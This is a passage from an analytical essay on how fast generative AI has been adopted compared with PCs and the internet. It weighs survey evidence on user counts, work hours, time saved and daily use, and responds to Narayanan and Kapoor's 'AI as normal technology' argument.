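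The surveys also disagree on the direction of change. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated in November 2026, lists three surveys that track use at work. Gallup and the RPS show it rising toward 50 percent, while the third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows it falling. The lab's overall figure for the RPS stops at May 2026, and if its work figure does too, that figure omits the August drop. If that wave were included, two of the three surveys would show a fall in their latest reading.

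### Korea and Europe

Overall use, at work or elsewhere, also looks stronger abroad. Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 and found that 63.5 percent had used generative AI at some point. The ITU estimates that fewer than one in ten Koreans were online in 1998, about three years after commercial internet access became widely available there. The ITU figure covers the whole population rather than just workers, but that can't explain the difference. Workers were a little over two-fifths of the population, so even if every internet user in 1998 had a job, less than a quarter of workers would have been online.

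In Korea, though, comparing the two technologies at the same age exaggerates generative AI's lead, because internet use took off just after that point. By 2000, more than 40 percent of the population was using the internet. Generative AI still reached the same level of use a few years faster, but that is a smaller lead than the factor of six or more in the same-age comparison.

*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) compared how far well-educated Europeans led in using each technology when similar shares of the public used it. Watanabe used Eurostat surveys of people aged 16 to 74. For each country, he took the share who had used generative AI in the past three months in 2025 and found the year when internet use was closest to that share. Sixteen countries had a match within five percentage points. In the median country, people with higher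 education led those with the least schooling by 28.6 points for generative AI, compared with 56.4 points for the internet. The gap in percentage points was smaller for generative AI in 15 of the 16 countries.

Watanabe's matched years also allow a rough comparison of speed, though he doesn't make one. They run from 2003 to 2010, or 8 to 15 years after the internet opened to commercial use in 1995. Generative AI reached similar levels in these countries in about three years. But the matching left out most of the countries where the internet spread early, such as Germany, France and Sweden, because internet use there was already too high when the surveys began. Generative AI's lead would probably be shorter there.

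The finding about education is less secure. Europe has more graduates than it did twenty years ago, so the same overall rate can hide different rates within each education group. When Watanabe matched countries in ways that partly allow for this, the gap shrank by only 10 or 11 points, in seven or eight countries. The difference between the technologies, measured as a ratio, failed one of his planned checks. He had also seen some of the data beforehand and expected the result. Still, the finding is a useful contrast with that of Bick and colleagues, who found that the U.S. education gap for generative AI resembled the one for early PCs.

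### The AI Index figure of 53 percent

Stanford HAI's statement that generative AI reached 53 percent adoption within three years seems to extend the result to the whole world. The report calls this "population-level adoption" without naming the population, and the next sentence of its summary is about differences between countries. Others call the figure global, including the blockchain company ZetaChain, which describes it as "53% global adoption" in the caption to its chart *Speed of AI Adoption by Technology*.

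The same caption credits the data to Harvard's Project on Workforce, whose adoption tracker publishes the RPS results. The RPS covers only the United States, and 53 percent falls between its readings for May and August 2025. A worldwide rate of 53 percent would mean around three billion adult users, but ChatGPT had fewer than a billion weekly users. That rate is also ruled out by a ranking in the AI Index's own chapter, based on Microsoft's estimates for late 2025, in which only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore exceed 50 percent and the United States is at 28.3 percent.

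Microsoft's 28.3 percent is just over half of 53 percent, for the same country in the same year. The two needn't match, because Microsoft estimates adoption from data on device and software use while the RPS is a survey, but the AI Index prints both without reconciling them. At 28.3 percent, generative AI in its third year would still be ahead of the 20 percent that Bick and colleagues give for computers in 1984, but by much less than at 53 percent. The AI Index's 53 percent isn't independent confirmation of the RPS result, because it comes from the RPS. The same is true of the 62 percent that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports for May 2026, which matches that month's RPS wave.

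## Does the lead hold once frequency, hours and cost are counted?

Most comparisons that put generative AI ahead of the PC and the internet count users, but users can differ enormously in how much they use a technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. Generative AI's adoption by 40 percent of American adults in two years seems to contradict this, so they examined how much those adults used it.

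The 40 percent came from the August 2024 wave of the RPS. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours because most people used it infrequently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan puts the two numbers together under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed". The comparison is a little unfair because the 40 percent includes people without jobs and people who used generative AI only outside work. In the same wave, Bick and colleagues found that 28 percent of workers used it for their jobs. That figure is a better comparison with the share of work hours, though the gap is still large.

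Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that buying a PC cost far more than opening a website. They concluded that by some measures generative AI adoption may have been "much slower than PC adoption". The blogger oliviahelens quotes this passage in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans made a similar argument in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* in May 2025. He accepted that adoption had been much faster than for PCs, the web or smartphones, but called the comparison skewed because ChatGPT is a website with constant media coverage, and nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for broadband to use it. He was puzzled that, despite these advantages, only 5 to 15 percent of people used such tools every day, while at least twice as many used them about once a week. He suggested that people may need time to form new habits, or that the right product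 may not exist yet, as with the mobile internet before the iPhone. He also thought that most people might eventually use generative AI as a feature of other software, in which case counts of chatbot users would miss much of its spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. But the episode still supports their distinction, because hundreds of millions of people had been using ChatGPT without using its most capable models.

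### How much working time does generative AI take up?

The RPS asks workers on how many days they used generative AI in the previous week, and roughly how long they spent "actively using" it on those days. Bick and colleagues combine the answers with each person's working hours:

$$\text{Share of hours} = \frac{\text{days of use} \times \text{hours of use per day}}{\text{hours worked in the week}}$$

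Respondents choose from ranges, so each person's result is also a range. Suppose someone worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on several of those days but not all, for 15 minutes to an hour each time. Their use would fall between about 1.3 percent of those hours (two days at 15 minutes) and 10 percent (four days at an hour).

In November 2024, people who had used generative AI at work in the past week spent between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their working hours using it. They made up 21.7 percent of workers, so the range for all workers, counting everyone else as zero, was 1.3 to 5.4 percent. This is higher than the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited, perhaps partly because the November survey offered more detailed answer choices than the August one.

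Later releases give a single figure for the share of work hours spent using generative AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 4.1 percent near the start of the series. Harvard University's tracker showed 5.3 percent even after the drop in August 2026, which is above the top of Narayanan and Kapoor's range but still only about one working hour in nineteen.

### Time saved per user

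Survey respondents also estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. In November 2024, users reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. (The upper bound for hours of use was also 5.4 percent, by coincidence.) About 26.5 percent of workers were users, so the savings came to 1.4 percent of all work hours.

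The later correction to the adoption rate lowers the estimated savings per user. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, still put total savings in late 2024 at 1.41 percent of working hours. But their corrected rate of adoption for work in that quarter is 31.0 percent, so the average user saved about 4.5 percent of their hours instead of 5.4. The table below divides total savings by the adoption rate for each wave.

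| Survey wave | Share of all work hours saved (percent) | Savings per user (percent of the user's hours) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.41 | 4.5 |
| February 2025 | 1.62 | 4.9 |
| May 2025 | 1.81 | 5.2 |
| August 2025 | 1.75 | 4.7 |
| November 2025 | 2.00 | 4.9 |
| February 2026 | 2.16 | 5.0 |
| May 2026 | 2.17 | 4.8 |
| August 2026 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Total time savings rose by about half over the period, and roughly two-thirds of that increase came from growth in the number of users. The rest came from savings per user, which rose by about 15 minutes per 40-hour week. That gain is doubtful because savings per user had reached 5.2 percent in May 2025 and then fell. Savings per user would show a slight decline if the uncorrected 5.4 percent were used as the starting point.

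Hours of use per user hardly changed either. If the 4.1 percent refers to late 2024, the average user then spent about 13 percent of working hours on generative AI, about the same as in August 2026. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on generative AI more heavily. That may be true of early adopters, since newcomers who use it lightly would pull the average down, but the averages alone can't establish it.

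These savings are also respondents' own guesses, and saving time does not always increase output. Suh and Oh estimate that generative AI reduced working time in Korea by 3.8 percent, but they found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and changes in their output. Workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job.

### Daily use and the range of tasks

Evans's range for daily use is consistent with the RPS. In late 2024, an uncorrected 9.2 percent of adults had used generative AI every day of the previous week. Of workers, 9.0 percent had used it on the job every workday, about a third of those who used it for work at all.

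Gallup's surveys show that daily use at work has since become somewhat more common. In autumn 2025, 12 percent of employed adults used AI in their jobs every day (Fortune, 2026). By February 2026 the share was 13 percent, and half of all workers used AI at least occasionally, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only about a quarter of the people who use AI at work therefore use it every day. Gallup asks about AI in general and only about use on the job, so these figures can't show whether Evans's range for the whole population has changed.

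Weekly use in the RPS has grown at about the same pace as adoption. In August 2024, 28.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, which was 85 percent of those who used it for work at all. In May 2026, the figures were 39.2 percent and 87 percent. Many more people use generative AI than in 2024, but the typical user doesn't seem to use it much more often.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupations, then showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O*NET, a database sponsored by the U.S. Labor Department. Workers marked the tasks they performed and those for which they regularly used generative AI.

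Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They found that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a usage rate of at least 50 percent among the people who performed them. The highest rate was 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses generative AI, such as computer research, people use it for different parts of their jobs.

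Use may deepen with experience. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and age, education and sex explained little of the variation between workers. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the technology where its benefits are clearest, then extend it to other work. If so, low intensity today may partly reflect how many users are new. But people who see many uses for a tool are also likely to start earlier, and they would probably use it for more tasks even if experience had no effect.

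### Does low cost make the lead less real?

Bick and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that cost matters, and attribute part of generative AI's lead outside work to its low cost. Early internet users had to pay for a modem and a subscription, and the most basic IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981. By contrast, DoNews put ChatGPT's paying users at just over 100 million in December 2026, so roughly eleven in twelve of its weekly users paid nothing.

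Generative AI did spread quickly, and its low cost explains why. Economists would expect a free product that runs on devices people already own to spread quickly. But cost matters if someone uses an adoption rate to measure value. A household that spent $1,500 on a computer in 1981 must have expected a lot from it, whereas a person can try ChatGPT out of mild curiosity. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption rates for PCs and generative AI at work don't imply equal benefits.

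Low cost also affects comparisons of hours per user. A high price keeps out people who would use a technology only a little, so its users are likely to be heavy users. A free service attracts light users, who lower the average. Comparing hours per user therefore favors the PC, while comparing the number of users favors generative AI. Average hours across the whole population, including non-users, is a fairer measure of how much people use a technology because it counts each user in proportion to their hours.

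Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism of the popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with Netflix, which required a subscription, with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first, and with social networks, which are of little use until other people join. They argue that two months of growth mostly measures curiosity, because people have barely begun to change how they work by then.

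In the rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the PC is the wrong comparison and that AI is more like search, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. That may be a better choice, but it doesn't show that generative AI spread faster than any of them, and it abandons the comparison with the PC. She also argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology, and that Narayanan and Kapoor could be entirely right about diffusion and still wrong to call AI "normal". This is a fair point about their wider thesis, but it has no bearing on which technology spread faster.

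### How heavily would people have had to use computers?

Supporting the claim that generative AI spread more slowly than the PC requires a figure for how much people used PCs when they were new. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figure in their passage on adoption speed. Bick and colleagues could not make the comparison from their main source, the CPS, because it recorded whether people used computers but not how much.

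But the table shows how heavily people would have had to use the older technologies to match generative AI. It assumes a 40-hour working week and uses the CPS figure for computers at work in 1984 and the ITU figure for the internet in 1997. Its late 2024 figures for generative AI predate the correction.

| Generative AI | Older technology | Use needed to match generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours, late 2024 | 25 percent of workers used computers | 2 to 9 hours a week per computer user |
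| 5.3 percent of work hours, August 2026 | 25 percent of workers used computers | 8.5 hours a week per computer user |
| 9.0 percent of workers used it every workday, late 2024 | 25 percent of workers used computers | 36 percent of computer users every workday |
| 9.2 percent of adults used it every day, late 2024 | 20 percent of people used the internet | 46 percent of internet users every day |

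Computer use at work in 1984 could easily have exceeded these levels. If a third of users spent 30 hours a week at a machine, the average among all users would have been at least 10 hours. Computer use was also more concentrated in certain occupations than generative AI use is. In 1984, more than half of workers in three broad occupation groups used computers, compared with fewer than a tenth in two others. In 2024, between 15 and 50 percent of workers in every group used generative AI. Secretaries who typed on word processors probably spent much more of the week at a keyboard than most people now spend using a chatbot.

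The objection is therefore plausible for work, but untested. The 1984 figure also includes mainframe users, some of whom were probably among the heaviest computer users. Counting hours would give them more weight, so it could make computers look further ahead than PCs alone were.

The objection is much weaker outside work. Only 5 percent of adults used a computer at home at any frequency in 1984, whereas 5.2 percent used generative AI outside work every day in late 2024. To match the total hours of generative AI use outside work, home computer users would have had to average almost seven times as many hours each as generative AI users did.

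The internet is harder to judge. Daily use by 46 percent of early internet users is not implausible, and correcting the 2024 survey for the users it missed would raise that threshold to a little over half. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who got online in the 1990s didn't use the internet much at first, because dial-up connections were slow and expensive and there were few websites. Their recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that the internet's early adoption may have been shallow too.

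### Tools that work unattended

Hours are also a poor measure of the use of a tool that can work by itself. A 1984 word processor generally needed someone at the keyboard, so time at the machine was a reasonable guide to use. Software engineers now give jobs to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An engineer who spends five minutes writing instructions, then leaves an agent working for three hours, might reasonably report five minutes of active use.

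oliviahelens also argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that surveys of adults leave out use by companies and through APIs, which let other software call an AI model directly. This is only partly true of the RPS, which asks workers about any generative AI they use for their jobs, including tools their employers provide. But if a company's software uses a model to sort customer emails automatically, there may be no user to survey.

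Time saved is a better measure of unattended work, since workers estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without generative AI. But the highest answer available in November 2024 was four hours or more, and a fifth of the workers who had used generative AI that week chose it. A worker whose agent did two days' work would give the same answer as one who saved half a day, so the survey could miss much of the growth in time saved among the heaviest users.

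Better tools can reduce hours of use because users finish the same job sooner. Between May and August 2026, hours of use fell from about 13.9 to 13.1 percent of the average user's working time, while savings per user rose from 4.8 to 5.2 percent. Faster tools could explain this, but changes this small could also be noise.
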